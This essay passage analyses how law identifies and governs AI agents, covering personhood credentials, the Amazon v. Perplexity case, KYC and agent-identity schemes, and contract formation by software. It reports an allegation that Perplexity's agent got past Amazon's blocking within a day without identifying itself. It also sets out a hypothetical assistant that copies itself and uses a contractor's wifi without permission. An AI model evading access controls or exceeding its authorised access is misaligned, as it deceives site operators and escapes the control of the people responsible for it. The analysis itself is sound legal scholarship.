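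Signing an agent's traffic is voluntary, and an operator who expects the agent to be blocked has little reason to do it. An unsigned visitor may therefore be a human or an agent whose operator chose not to sign. This makes signatures more useful to a site that wants to admit known agents than to one that wants to keep all agents out.

Personhood credentials put the burden of proof on humans instead. Adler and colleagues gave the first full statement of the idea in *Personhood Credentials* (2024):

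1. An issuer, perhaps a government, checks that an applicant is a human who does not already have a credential from that issuer.
2. The person stores the credential on a device.
3. When a website asks, the device proves that it holds a valid credential without revealing whose it is.
4. The website gets a pseudonym that stays the same on later visits but differs from the one any other site gets.

The website can then limit each human to one account, or permanently ban a troublemaker, without learning anyone's name. Even if sites and issuers pool their records, they should not be able to link a person's pseudonyms. Adler and colleagues base the scheme on two things AI systems could not do: pass as a human in person and break modern cryptography.

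The scheme doesn't stop a person from lending the credential to an agent, as Adler and colleagues acknowledge. But a person who gets only one credential can't use it to run ten thousand accounts. The credential is therefore better at limiting how many accounts one person controls than at showing whether a person or an agent is using them, and the number of accounts is most of the problem with spam and rigged votes.

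World ID, the best-known deployment, launched in 2023, before the paper came out. It was created by a company that OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded, and it scans people's irises to make sure that nobody enrols twice. It reached the United States in 2025 and had enrolled about 12 million people by the middle of that year, although Spain's privacy regulator, among others, had ordered it to stop collecting scans. EU countries must offer their residents a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026, and the law provides for pseudonyms. A group of cryptographers warned in 2024 that the wallet's planned design would let organisations link a person's uses of it, which Adler and colleagues wanted to prevent.

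### Amazon v. Perplexity

The most important court case so far on whether a website may keep agents out is *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*. It concerns Comet, a web browser that the AI company Perplexity released in 2025. Comet runs on the user's computer and has an optional agent called the Assistant. Smith (2026) explains in the appeals court's opinion that when a user asks for something from Amazon, the Assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next.

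Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that the company's AI products could not use its store. The dispute was mainly about Comet's failure to use a user-agent string showing when its agent was active, which would have let Amazon block the agent. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that, according to the complaint, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and Perplexity released a version that got past it within 24 hours. The parties dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed how Comet identified itself. On 31 October, Amazon's lawyer accused Perplexity of covertly intruding into Amazon's websites (Kaba, *Demand to Cease and Desist*, 2025). Amazon sued within days, arguing that a trespass with "code rather than a lockpick" was still unlawful (Insurance Journal, *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping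 Tool*, 2025).

The suit relied on a similar Californian law and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The federal act covers "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies during a case. She found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered customers' accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) says that, on this view, an agent's access may be unlawful "even where the user has granted the agent permission".

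Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 appeals ruling, according to the legal news site Mondaq. Power ran a service that combined people's contacts from several social networks. With its users' consent, it caused promotional messages to go out through Facebook, and it continued after Facebook told it to stop. The judges compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and arrives at the bank with a shotgun. The friend can give permission to open the box, but the bank can still refuse entry to the building. Similarly, a customer can share the contents of an Amazon account, but Amazon owns the computers that hold them.

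The Ninth Circuit appeals court suspended Chesney's order while it considered the case, then threw out the order on 4 August. Judge Smith reasoned that "whoever" in the statute means a person, and that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The person accessing Amazon's servers therefore had to be either the user or Perplexity. The judges attributed the access to the user because the browser on the user's computer contacted Amazon's servers directly and Perplexity's servers never did. They also noted that courts must read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour, and that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary shoppers accomplices to a crime.

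The ruling did not settle whether a customer's permission is enough. Because Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers, the judges did not need to decide who could authorise access, and *Power Ventures* still stands. Smith limited the holding to these facts and left open whether Perplexity might control the Assistant in a way that would count as access.

The ruling therefore depends more on where the browser runs than on how independently the agent acts. Some agents use a browser in their maker's data centre, so the maker's computers contact the shop directly. A court could attribute that access to the maker even if the agent followed the same instructions and bought the same ink as one running on a home computer. The maker might then be liable for a closely supervised agent in its data centre but not for one that ran all night on a customer's computer.

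On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case (FindLaw, 2026). The court refused on 10 September and left the August ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. According to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026), the new complaint relies on contract law instead of hacking law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what its own servers did. The August ruling depended on what those servers do, so proof of the accusation could matter a good deal.

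### An instrument or a separate visitor

Perplexity argued in court that the Assistant is an instrument of its user, much like Apple's Safari browser when it fills in an address at checkout. EFF, a digital-rights group that supported Perplexity, also says that users operate the tool. This view fits in that the user wants the goods, owns the account and pays, but it fits less well the more the agent decides. Safari doesn't choose which kettle to buy, and the Assistant's choices depend on instructions from Perplexity's servers.

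In public, Perplexity compared its agent to a hired worker instead. It accused Amazon of not believing in "your right to hire labor", in a post that Customer Experience Dive quoted. This comparison helps Perplexity less than the browser comparison does, because an employee is a separate visitor, and a shop that admits a customer can usually still turn away the customer's assistant.

Amazon treats the agent as a separate visitor from another business. It compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Amazon also told the court that Comet might miss the best price or delivery option and could create security risks. Smith found the evidence for these harms weak, partly because, according to Perplexity, Amazon's own expert could not fully reproduce the risks.

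The best argument for Amazon's reading is that Amazon has to run and protect its computers. The strongest objection is that a shop with the power to exclude agents can choose to exclude only its competitors' agents. Perplexity says Amazon wants to protect its advertising, and Amazon launched its own AI agents in 2025.

The two readings are partly compatible. A court could treat an agent as its user's instrument when deciding who made a purchase, while a shop could treat it as a separate visitor when deciding whom to let in. The appeals court allowed for this when it noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

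Amazon began to block Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, on 20 September. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reported that Amazon had first asked Meta to remove it from the assistant, and that it cited security, privacy and transparency. Shoppers saw a notice that an unauthorised AI agent was breaking conditions they had agreed to. Amazon says Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, while Meta says Muse cannot see passwords.

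A contract term of this kind is a category-based rule addressed to the customer, so Amazon doesn't have to show that Meta "accessed" anything. But customers may not know which features of their browser count as an AI agent. Amazon also has to detect the agents, and any detector that makes mistakes will block some people who are shopping for themselves.

### Laws that make bots identify themselves

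Other rules use the same category to require honesty. California's bot law, in force since 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. A person who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious.

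Disclosure rules require less detection than bans do, because whoever deploys a chatbot already knows that it is one. Mistakes also do less harm. A company that labels a borderline system unnecessarily loses little, whereas a shop that mistakes a person for a bot stops them from buying anything. Fraudsters will ignore the duty to disclose, so a regulator still has to find undisclosed bots. But it can investigate for months and demand records, while a website has to judge a visitor in the time a page takes to load.

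These laws might not have helped Amazon, because they protect people from being fooled by a machine, and Comet mostly deals with Amazon's servers. The EU duty covers interaction with natural persons. California's law covers accounts whose actions are all or nearly all automated, which hardly describes a customer's own account that an agent uses occasionally.

A legislature could extend the duty to require agents to identify themselves to websites. Amazon wants this, but it also wants websites to be free to refuse agents that identify themselves. The second demand undermines the first, because a maker has a strong reason not to identify its agent if doing so consistently gets the agent blocked. A disclosure duty would probably work better if websites could refuse an agent only for something it does, such as overloading their servers or storing passwords.

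## Knowing the customer when an agent uses the account

A bank has more time than a website to identify its customers. It can ask for documents, check them over several days and turn away anyone it cannot identify. Financial regulators require these checks, and monitoring of the account afterwards, under a duty called "know your customer", or KYC. The aim is to make it harder for criminals to move money anonymously. But the customer is the account holder, so if the holder gives the login to an AI agent, even a bank that knows its customer well may know nothing about the agent choosing the payments.

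### What a bank has to find out

The American customer identification rule applies when a "person" opens a new account. The regulations define "person" to include humans, companies, partnerships, trusts and anything else with legal personality. An AI agent has no legal personality, so it cannot be the customer. FindLaw's *§ 31.1020.100 Definitions* also covers accounts opened for "an entity that is not a legal person, such as a civic club". In that case the customer is the individual who opens the account, just as a parent is the customer when opening an account for a small child. The rule's drafters had clubs in mind, but the provision suggests a sensible approach to agents too, which is for the bank to identify the human who opens the account for the agent to use.

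Suppose a tile wholesaler applies for an account. Under the rules in eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations, the bank has four main jobs:

1. It collects the company's name, address and taxpayer identification number. (From a human it would also need a date of birth.)
2. It verifies these details, perhaps from the certificate of incorporation, until it has a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is. It also checks the name against government lists of suspected terrorists.
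3. It identifies the humans behind the company.
4. It works out what the company will use the account for, monitors the transactions and reports suspicious ones.

eCFR's *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers* defines a company's "beneficial owners" as each individual who owns at least 25% of it, plus one individual with significant responsibility for running it. If four people own 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the wholesaler, the bank identifies the two largest owners and, say, the chief executive, who may be one of them. The bank can accept the company's statement of who these people are unless it knows of a reason to doubt it, but it still has to verify each person's identity.

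Banks used to have to identify and verify a company's beneficial owners again, with some exceptions, whenever it opened another account. *Exceptive Relief from Requirement to Identify and Verify Beneficial Owners* (2026), an order from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, now requires them to repeat the checks only if they have reason to doubt the information or if their own risk procedures call for it. In November FinCEN proposed to make this change permanent. Sanneh (2026) notes in *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements* that the administration has also eliminated most reporting of owners to the government. A bank's file may therefore be the best record investigators can get of who is behind a company.

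Other countries' rules are much the same because they implement the standard of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering. Its Recommendation 10 covers identifying the customer and the owners, understanding the purpose of the relationship, and monitoring it. An EU regulation that applies from 10 July 2027 imposes similar duties directly on firms in every member state and bans banks and crypto companies from keeping anonymous accounts.

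The FATF standard and the EU regulation also require a bank to identify any person who purports to act on the customer's behalf, and to verify that the customer authorised them. A clerk who makes the wholesaler's payments may therefore have to prove who they are and that the company authorised them. Read literally, the duty does not cover an AI agent that makes the same payments, because the agent is not a person.

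### Identity and activity

KYC combines a category-based rule for identifying customers with a function-based rule for monitoring transactions. Identification begins when a person opens an account, but a bank must look into a suspicious transfer whoever or whatever sent it. FinCEN and the banking regulators warn in guidance that identifying customers does not by itself satisfy a bank's duty to report suspicious activity.

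Monitoring still depends partly on identification. The Federal Register's *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016) explains that the bank uses what it learns about a customer at the start as a baseline for judging what the customer does later. For example, a $9,000 transfer to a tile factory is normal for the wholesaler but odd for a student.

An agent can suddenly make the bank's baseline for a customer's activity out of date. Suppose a retired teacher who makes ten payments a week installs an agent that buys and resells concert tickets, and the account now makes 200 payments a week. A thief with the teacher's password could produce the same pattern, so the bank can phone the teacher to check. But if most such calls turn out to concern legitimate agents, the bank will have a reason to make its monitoring less sensitive, which would help thieves.

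### Three agents with money

Identification works best when a customer lets an agent use their existing account. The bank knows whose money it is and whom to contact, and investigators know where to start. But the bank does not know whether the customer or the agent sent a particular payment, what the customer told the agent to do, or whether a forged email misled the agent. The customer may also not want to tell the bank about the agent, because many banks' terms forbid sharing login details with third parties.

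Suppose the wholesaler runs 500 agents through one account, and each makes 12 payments a day. One day, an agent accepts forged invoices and sends all 12 of its payments to a fraudster. From its KYC checks, the bank knows the names of the company, its main owners and one manager, but possibly none of them knows which agent is at fault. Only 0.2% of the 6,000 payments the bank sees that day are unusual, so it will probably miss them. If it could tell which agent sent each payment, it would see that one agent's behaviour had changed completely.

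The wholesaler could get much of this benefit by opening a separate account for each agent. FinCEN's February order makes that easier, because the bank no longer has to identify or reconfirm the same owners 500 times. The order does not mention agents. FinCEN issued it in response to complaints from banks that the old requirement was extremely burdensome when a customer opened several accounts on the same day.

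Identification fails altogether when an agent controls its own crypto wallet and has no named owner. A program can create a wallet just by generating a cryptographic key, without anyone opening a bank account, so the American rule never applies. The EU's ban on anonymous accounts covers companies that hold crypto for customers, but not wallets that users control themselves.

Monitoring works better here because anyone can see every transfer on most blockchains, so analysts can follow stolen coins between wallets without knowing who holds them. They may get a name if the coins reach an exchange that has identified its customer, and the issuers of some dollar-backed coins can freeze those coins. But an agent that buys computing power from a seller who accepts crypto may never need an exchange, so investigators could trace its transfers and still have nobody to prosecute.

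Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) worry that an agent could build up wealth this way. They consider extending KYC across the economy but think this would be onerous and hard to apply evenly. They suggest instead that AI developers train agents to refuse to use cryptocurrency unless a human explicitly tells them to. This might restrain an agent that drifts from its instructions, but not one whose owner tells it to use cryptocurrency or retrains the model.

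### Know Your Agent

Gordon (2026), in *'Know your agent'*, quotes Zhuoqun Bian, an executive at the Chinese payments group Ant, on what a bank should find out when an agent starts a transaction: "Who's the agent? Who does it belong to? Who authorized it?" When the agent uses a verified account, KYC checks give the bank a fair idea of who the agent belongs to. Know Your Agent proposals are also meant to identify the agent and whoever authorized it.

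The most detailed proposal comes from the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), which oversees a worldwide system of 20-character codes for companies and other organisations. Its *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) describes an "Agent Mandate Credential", a digitally signed record of what an agent may do. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu would have agents register under pseudonyms. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, had earlier made a stricter proposal on her own in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), arguing that the law should require agents to register publicly, much as companies do.

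| | GLEIF's mandate credential | Pseudonymous ID (Hadfield and colleagues) | Public registration (Hadfield) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it contains | Permitted actions, spending limits, permitted payees, period of validity | A pseudonym, linked to a profile of the agent's models, test results, principal and authority | The agent's identity and, in most versions, a human or business that answers for it |
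| Who issues it | An authorised officer of the company | An independent registry | A register created by law |
| How it leads to a legal entity | Signatures link the agent to the officer and the officer to the company's code | The registry knows the principal | The link is on the public record |
| How it ends | The company revokes it | The principal withdraws the agent's authority | The state cancels the registration |
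| Must others check it? | No law would require it | No | Yes |

Suppose the wholesaler's finance director wants an agent to change up to $50,000 a day into euros until the end of March. The director already has a credential from the company that proves the director's role, and uses it to sign the agent's mandate. To change $30,000, the agent sends the payment provider the instruction with the whole chain of credentials, so it never needs the company's bank password. The provider verifies the company, the director's role and the mandate. It checks that nobody has revoked the mandate and that $30,000 is within the limit, and then makes the exchange.

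A payment may need to be stopped even when the mandate is valid, for example because the payee came under sanctions that morning or the company has used up its budget. GLEIF therefore proposes that a separate system check such conditions at the moment of payment. It lists five candidates to run that system, including the company's bank and the company itself, but does not choose among them. The choice matters because whoever runs the system can block payments and may have to explain why it allowed a payment that should have been stopped.

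GLEIF has an interest in a scheme built on its own codes, but it points out several unsolved problems, including delegation. An agent may hand parts of a job to helpers, and GLEIF has not decided whether the agent could pass on its mandate or whether each helper would need a new one from a human. If each helper needed a new one, a lead agent with 999 helpers, like the one in Anthropic's mathematical proof, would need 999 human signatures. If agents can pass on mandates, a provider may have to check a chain of a dozen delegations, and a stolen key near the top would compromise every delegation below it.

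Even without delegation, copies of an agent can together exceed its transaction limit. Suppose someone makes ten copies of the currency agent, each with the same key, and each copy uses a different payment provider. Every provider sees a valid mandate and a transaction within the $50,000 limit, but the company exchanges $500,000 in total. A card issuer prevents this by keeping a running total, but GLEIF notes that no single intermediary does so on open payment networks.

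Hadfield's proposal starts from the fact that anyone who wants to sue must know whom to name and where to send the papers. Companies must register this information, so claimants don't have to trace the shareholders. Hadfield argues that agents that trade for days without their users will need something equivalent, and that they may eventually need to be able to sue and be sued themselves.

Registration could also give the state a way to stop an agent from doing business. American employers face penalties if they fail to check that a new worker may legally work. If businesses faced similar penalties for dealing with an unregistered agent, an agent that lost its registration would quickly lose its customers and suppliers. This would work well against an agent that depends on law-abiding businesses, but less well against one that trades mostly with other unregistered agents or with sellers abroad.

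The pseudonymous scheme makes checks optional, so industry could adopt it without new legislation. A shop could ignore an agent's identity, confirm only that it has a registered ID, or ask for details of its authority. But a shop that wants the sale has little reason to check, so withdrawing an ID would do much less to stop a harmful agent than if checks were required.

### What governments have done

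Governments have mostly discussed the problem or supported industry's work on it. Singapore's media and technology regulator published a governance framework for agents in January 2026. In September, Ant International, Mastercard and Visa announced a project to make their systems recognise one another's trusted agents. They are working through a platform convened by Singapore's central bank. In Britain, a forum of four regulators has pointed to the need to identify who controls an agent. The International Monetary Fund has published a note on agents in payments.

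At a hearing on 2 September, members of the US House Financial Services Committee asked about identity controls for payments that software starts, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* (2026). The hearing also covered digital currencies and securities. FinCEN's November proposal would change what information banks collect about company owners, but none of the three main changes listed in WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) concerns agents.

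Argentina's bill on automated companies and a proposal introduced in Delaware in July for an "Artificial Intelligence Company" would instead give banks a new kind of customer. None of the measures described here obliges a bank to find out which agent is using an account.

### Thin and thick identity

*How to Count AIs*, by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, distinguishes "thin" from "thick" identity. Thin identity ties each of an agent's acts to a human principal, much as KYC ties a transaction to a customer. Thick identity, which is harder to establish, separates one agent from another. Arbel and colleagues think the law will need thick identity because agents will sometimes cause harm without asking or telling any human. In those cases, a penalty could change the agent's behaviour only if it fell on the agent that caused the harm.

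They illustrate the difficulty with a story set in 2030. Someone at home accepts an AI assistant's offer to speed up their internet. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, which consult AI systems from several other companies. Three months later the FBI visits, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's wifi without permission. Some of the programs involved no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that authorised the connection.

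The assistant and its copies could count as one agent, since they started out identical, or as 18, since each had its own task and memory. The other companies' systems could count as separate agents or as parts of a group with one goal. Thin identity is easier to handle, since the copies can be traced to the person who accepted the offer. But tracing is less clear when it reaches an outside mapping service that says its AI systems only passed on other people's data.

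This legal difficulty rarely arises with humans, because a person's body, memory and intentions stay together. An agent's model, memory, instructions, tools and credentials can all change separately. Suppose an agent has paid the wholesaler's invoices for six months without a mistake, and then its maker replaces the underlying model. The new model might fall for a forgery that the old one would have caught. If the bank treats it as the same agent, it trusts the new model because of the old one's record. If the bank treats it as a new agent, it has to restart its assessment after every update, which may be every month or two.

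GLEIF would keep an agent's identifier the same when the agent changes, and separately record each change and the period for which the company authorised each version. It does not yet know how a bank could confirm that the version running is the one the company approved. Hadfield and colleagues want IDs to track which agents came from which, and to work for agents that last anywhere from 20 milliseconds to 20 years.

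Proposals differ on how far to go in identifying agents. A draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, would give agents identities and credentials separate from their users'. GLEIF expects agreement on what counts as a single agent to take a long time, and would concentrate for now on what each agent may do and who authorised it. GLEIF's approach seems sufficient for most payments. A provider can refuse to exchange $80,000 under a $50,000 mandate without deciding whether the agent is the same one that used the account yesterday. After a fraud, however, the company has to decide which agents to switch off, and a record of what they were all allowed to do won't identify the faulty one.

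### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal form, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", to provide both kinds of identity. Humans would own an A-corp and AI agents would run it. It could hold property, make contracts and appear in court. Its acts would have legal effect only if they carried its digital certificate. The owner would give the certificate to a managing agent, which could grant limited permissions to other agents. The law would provide thin identity directly by requiring every A-corp to have identifiable human owners.

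Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to develop from the agents' own incentives. Agents need money and computing power to pursue their goals, and the A-corp would own both. Suppose a managing agent controls $50,000 and is trying to build a translation business. If it shares full control with an agent that is trying to speculate in stocks, it may lose the money, so it has a reason to share control only with agents that have the same goal. A-corps whose managers choose badly will tend to run out of money, so the survivors should each have fairly consistent goals and respond sensibly to fines. A court could fine an A-corp without counting the agents inside it, just as it can fine a company without listing the staff.

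This argument holds only if agents plan ahead and protect their resources. Even then, the tendency it describes may take years to have much effect, and a badly run A-corp could do serious harm before it went bankrupt. If 1,000 A-corps run on the same model and a court fines one, the fine deters the others only if their agents learn about it and take it into account. Arbel and colleagues do not expect enough people to adopt the form voluntarily, so they also consider making it compulsory.

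An A-corp would fit awkwardly into existing KYC rules. Suppose five people own 20% each, so none reaches the 25% threshold, and an agent makes all the decisions. The bank must still identify one individual with significant responsibility for running the company, but there may be no such person. The owners would probably nominate one of themselves, and the bank would learn little about how the company makes decisions.

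### Cost, privacy and exclusion

Banks already complain about the cost of KYC, and agents could multiply it. GLEIF notes that the cost of checking credentials rises with the length of the chain and the number of payments. A provider can save money by reusing the result of an earlier check, but it may miss a revocation. If the provider checks every ten minutes, an agent that pays once a second could make up to 600 payments between its company revoking the mandate and the next check.

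Hadfield and colleagues reply that checks should depend on the stakes. Humans need identification to open a bank account but not to buy something with cash, and agents could likewise make small purchases without it. This would remove much of the burden. But somebody would still have to add up linked payments, which requires some way to recognise the agent.

A registry that can trace every agent could reveal much of what their principals buy and read. The pseudonyms are meant to prevent this. In the most protective version, a neutral third party would hold the sensitive records and release them only through a legal process after an agent had caused harm. That should protect principals from a curious shopkeeper, but it offers less protection against a hacker who breaks into the records, or in a country whose courts approve every government request. GLEIF's credentials reveal the company behind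 an agent to anyone who checks them, but this is a smaller concern because company names are usually public.

Identification rules can also shut out people who lack the right documents. FinCEN's November proposal would stop banks from accepting an individual taxpayer identification number in place of a Social Security number when they identify a company's owners. Many immigrants have only the taxpayer number. The proposal would also confirm that banks may ask about immigration status and permission to work where other risk factors justify it. FinCEN says these changes protect banks from illicit finance, while WilmerHale calls them politically controversial and advises banks to proceed carefully. If every agent's credential had to be traceable to a person a bank had identified, people who could not open an account could not use agents in business either.

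Rules can make allowances for such people. The American customer identification rule lets someone without a home address give a relative's, and it requires banks to have a procedure for customers who cannot show photo identification. Agent credentials could allow similar alternatives. GLEIF's scheme would need more adaptation because it begins with a legal entity identifier, which most small companies and nearly all individuals lack. A bank that has already identified a customer could perhaps issue a credential for that customer's agent.

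Strict rules might also make agents harder to trace. Hadfield and colleagues warn that agents may move to less regulated payment systems if ordinary ones are too difficult to use. A bank could lose sight of an agent it turns away for lacking a credential, but it can at least monitor what the agent does if it lets it make small payments from an identified customer's account.

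## Contracts made by software

An online shop rarely checks its customers the way a bank does, and it takes orders from anyone with a working card. If an AI agent places an order, the shop needs to know whether it has made a contract and with whom.

A contract usually needs an offer, which proposes definite terms, and an acceptance, by which the other side agrees to them. Both sides have to assent, but courts judge assent mostly by how words and conduct would look to a reasonable person, so someone who clicks "Buy now" without paying attention has still agreed to buy. This test can also be applied to messages sent by software. If a shop's computer confirms an order while all the staff are asleep, few people would doubt that the shop has agreed to the sale. The test helps less in deciding whose agreement a message expresses when software chose what to buy.

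Stern and Greenwood's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* describes a hypothetical shopping agent that buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one. Suppose the buyer told his agent to get one mug, the mugs cost $50 each, and the shop charged his card $5,000 and shipped all 100 before he noticed.

### Electronic agents

American law dealt with automated orders long before today's AI agents. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a model statute from 1999. Every state except New York has enacted it, according to the law firm Proskauer. It applies when both parties have agreed to deal electronically, and it leaves most of contract law unchanged.

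UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means used independently to start an action or respond to one, "without review or action by an individual". The definition is function-based because it depends on how someone uses the program, not how the program works. It covers a script that reorders printer paper every month, and it seems to cover an AI agent that compares 40 mugs and picks one. An agent whose user approves every purchase may fall outside the definition, but then the user makes the contract by clicking.

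Section 14 lets electronic agents form contracts with each other or with a human. Under the Code of Virginia's *Automated transactions* (2000), two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". The Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts* has nearly the same wording. According to the official comments on section 14, when no human is involved, the intention necessary for assent "flows from the programming and use of the machine".

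Under section 9, an electronic record or signature is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. Anyone may prove this in any manner, for example by showing that a reliable login procedure protected the account. Under the official comment, the acts of a person's electronic agent count as the person's own. The shop could therefore use its login records to show that the order for 100 mugs was the buyer's. Section 9 also provides that the order's legal effect depends on the circumstances and other law, so the buyer may still have a defence.

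The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also protects contracts made through electronic agents, but only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", which the act doesn't define. The law firm Baker McKenzie reads the clause to mean that software can bind a principal, but that courts have some room to decide when attribution is appropriate. The condition may matter most in New York, whose own statute has no express provision on electronic agents. Another firm, Proskauer, thinks a New York court might apply E-SIGN or borrow from UETA.

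The software is still not a person, so the shop's claim is against the buyer.

### Whose error it was

UETA has a rule on errors that seems at first to protect him. Under section 10(2), an individual may cancel the effect of an electronic record that resulted from an error the individual made "in dealing with the electronic agent of another person", if the agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The individual must promptly notify the other side after learning of the error, take reasonable steps to return anything received, and not have benefited from it. The parties can't contract out of this protection.

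Stern and Greenwood read section 10(2) as letting customers reverse a purchase if their shopping agent gave them no way to prevent or correct its mistake. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* reads it similarly and adds that the protection applies even if the user made the error. But the wording covers only errors that the individual made while dealing with someone else's software.

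| How the order came to be for 100 mugs | Who erred | Does section 10(2) help the buyer? |
|---|---|---|
| He types 100 instead of 1 at the shop's automated checkout, which has no confirmation page | The buyer | Yes |
| He types 1, and the shop's own assistant records 100 | The shop's software | No, but the shop would struggle to show that he ordered 100 |
| He tells his own agent to buy 1, and it orders 100 | The buyer's agent | No |
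| He tells his own agent to buy 100 when he means 1 | The buyer | Probably not, because the agent is his own |

One could defend the broader reading in the last case by calling the agent the electronic agent of the company that supplies it, and not the buyer's, since the company writes many of its instructions and perhaps runs it on its own servers. A buyer who mistyped the quantity would then have erred in dealing with another person's agent. But UETA attributes the order to the buyer because the agent is his, and he can hardly call it the company's only when it overspends. This reading would also not help him in the original example, because he asked for one mug and made no error.

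The official comment on section 10 treats an error by an electronic agent as a system error and refers it to other rules. One of these is section 10(1), which applies when the parties have agreed on a security procedure to catch errors. If the buyer and the shop had agreed that the shop would text him a code for any order above $1,000, and the shop forgot to, he could probably escape the order, but few shoppers have such an agreement.

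Otherwise the buyer has to rely on the general law of mistake. Stern and Greenwood set out the usual American test for a mistake by one party. The mistake must concern a basic assumption behind the contract and have a material effect that hurts the mistaken party, and that party must not bear the risk of the mistake. It must also be true either that the other side had reason to know of the mistake or that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable, meaning grossly unfair.

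The shop might have reason to know of the mistake if a household that has never bought more than two of anything orders 100 mugs, but not if it orders three. The condition about risk is harder to predict, because a court could hold that anyone who lets an agent shop unsupervised accepts that it will sometimes make mistakes. It is also unclear who was mistaken, since the buyer knew nothing of the order and the agent isn't a person whose beliefs the law recognises. Singapore's courts faced this difficulty with trading programs in *Quoine v. B2C2*.

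Stern and Greenwood give suppliers good practical advice, even if their reading of section 10(2) is too generous. They recommend letting customers review and correct an order before it becomes final. A buyer who sees "100 mugs, $5,000" on a confirmation page can cancel, and if he confirms, he will find it hard to deny that he agreed.

### Why agency law requires a person

The common law of agency governs people who act for others, such as a buyer for a department store. Despite its name, an electronic agent is not an agent in this sense. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential 2006 summary of American case law, requires both the principal and the agent to be persons. Its commentary treats a program as an instrument of its user, even if the program malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user anticipated.

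The personhood requirement is category-based, but it has a functional explanation. A legal agent has to agree to act for the principal, owes the principal loyalty, and may have to pay for exceeding the principal's instructions. UETA imposes no duties on the software, so the software does not need to be a person.

The difference could change who pays for the mugs. Suppose the buyer had instead sent a human assistant with actual authority, meaning permission from the principal (here, the buyer), to buy one mug. An order for 100 would still bind the buyer if the assistant had apparent authority, which exists when the principal's own words or conduct lead the other side to reasonably believe that the agent has permission. If the buyer had told the shop that the assistant handled all his orders, the shop would have a fair argument, though an order this large might have made it suspicious. Without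 either kind of authority, the buyer would not owe the $5,000 unless he later approved the purchase, for instance by keeping the mugs. The shop could claim its loss from the assistant, because someone who makes a contract for another person implicitly promises that they have the authority to do so.

When the agent is an AI, the shop has no assistant to sue. A court that applied the rules on authority but dropped the requirement that an agent be a person might therefore leave the loss with the shop, which could not see the buyer's instructions. A court that treated the agent as a tool would start from the position that the buyer bears the loss. The buyer was better placed than the shop to prevent the error, for example by giving the agent a card with a $100 limit, so this second result is less harsh than it looks.

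The company that supplies the AI agent could become the buyer's legal agent, since the law treats a company as a person. The company would then owe the buyer loyalty and might have to compensate the shop if it exceeded its authority. Stern and Greenwood warn suppliers to think carefully before taking on this role, and suggest that other businesses might specialise in it.

### Unexpected acts in the UN model law

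The UN Commission on International Trade Law adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. Like UETA, it has no force until a legislature enacts it. It covers computer systems that can act without a human reviewing or intervening in each action. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, the model law attributes a system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. An unexpected result does not by itself defeat attribution.

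A separate article limits when the other party can rely on an unexpected action. The shop could not rely on the order for 100 mugs if the buyer could not reasonably have expected it and the shop knew, or should have known, that he did not expect it. This rule fits software better than the law of mistake does, because it does not require showing that the buyer, who was asleep, held a mistaken belief.

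As people learn how agents fail, one of the two conditions could become easier to meet and the other harder. If agents were notorious for confusing quantities, a careful shop would query an order for 100 mugs, so the buyer could more easily show that the shop should have known of the error. But he would find it harder to show that he could not have expected it. A court could avoid this problem by asking whether he should have expected this particular order, rather than whether he knew that agents sometimes make mistakes.

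### Signatures, seals and shoppers in Europe

EU law on electronic signatures relies more on categories. Under the eIDAS regulation of 2014, only a natural person can sign. A legal person applies an electronic seal, which is evidence that a document came from that organisation and that nobody has altered it. An AI agent cannot sign or seal a document in its own name.

A company can let software apply its seal to thousands of invoices a night, and an agent could do the same job. People have less freedom to delegate signing, because the more secure kinds of signature require the signatory to have sole control of the signing key, with a high level of confidence. The matching rule for seals requires only control. If someone gave an agent free use of their personal signing key, the resulting signatures might no longer meet the standard.

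This rarely matters for shopping, since a sale of mugs needs no signature. It matters more for contracts that must be written and signed under national law, such as certain loans and guarantees in some countries.

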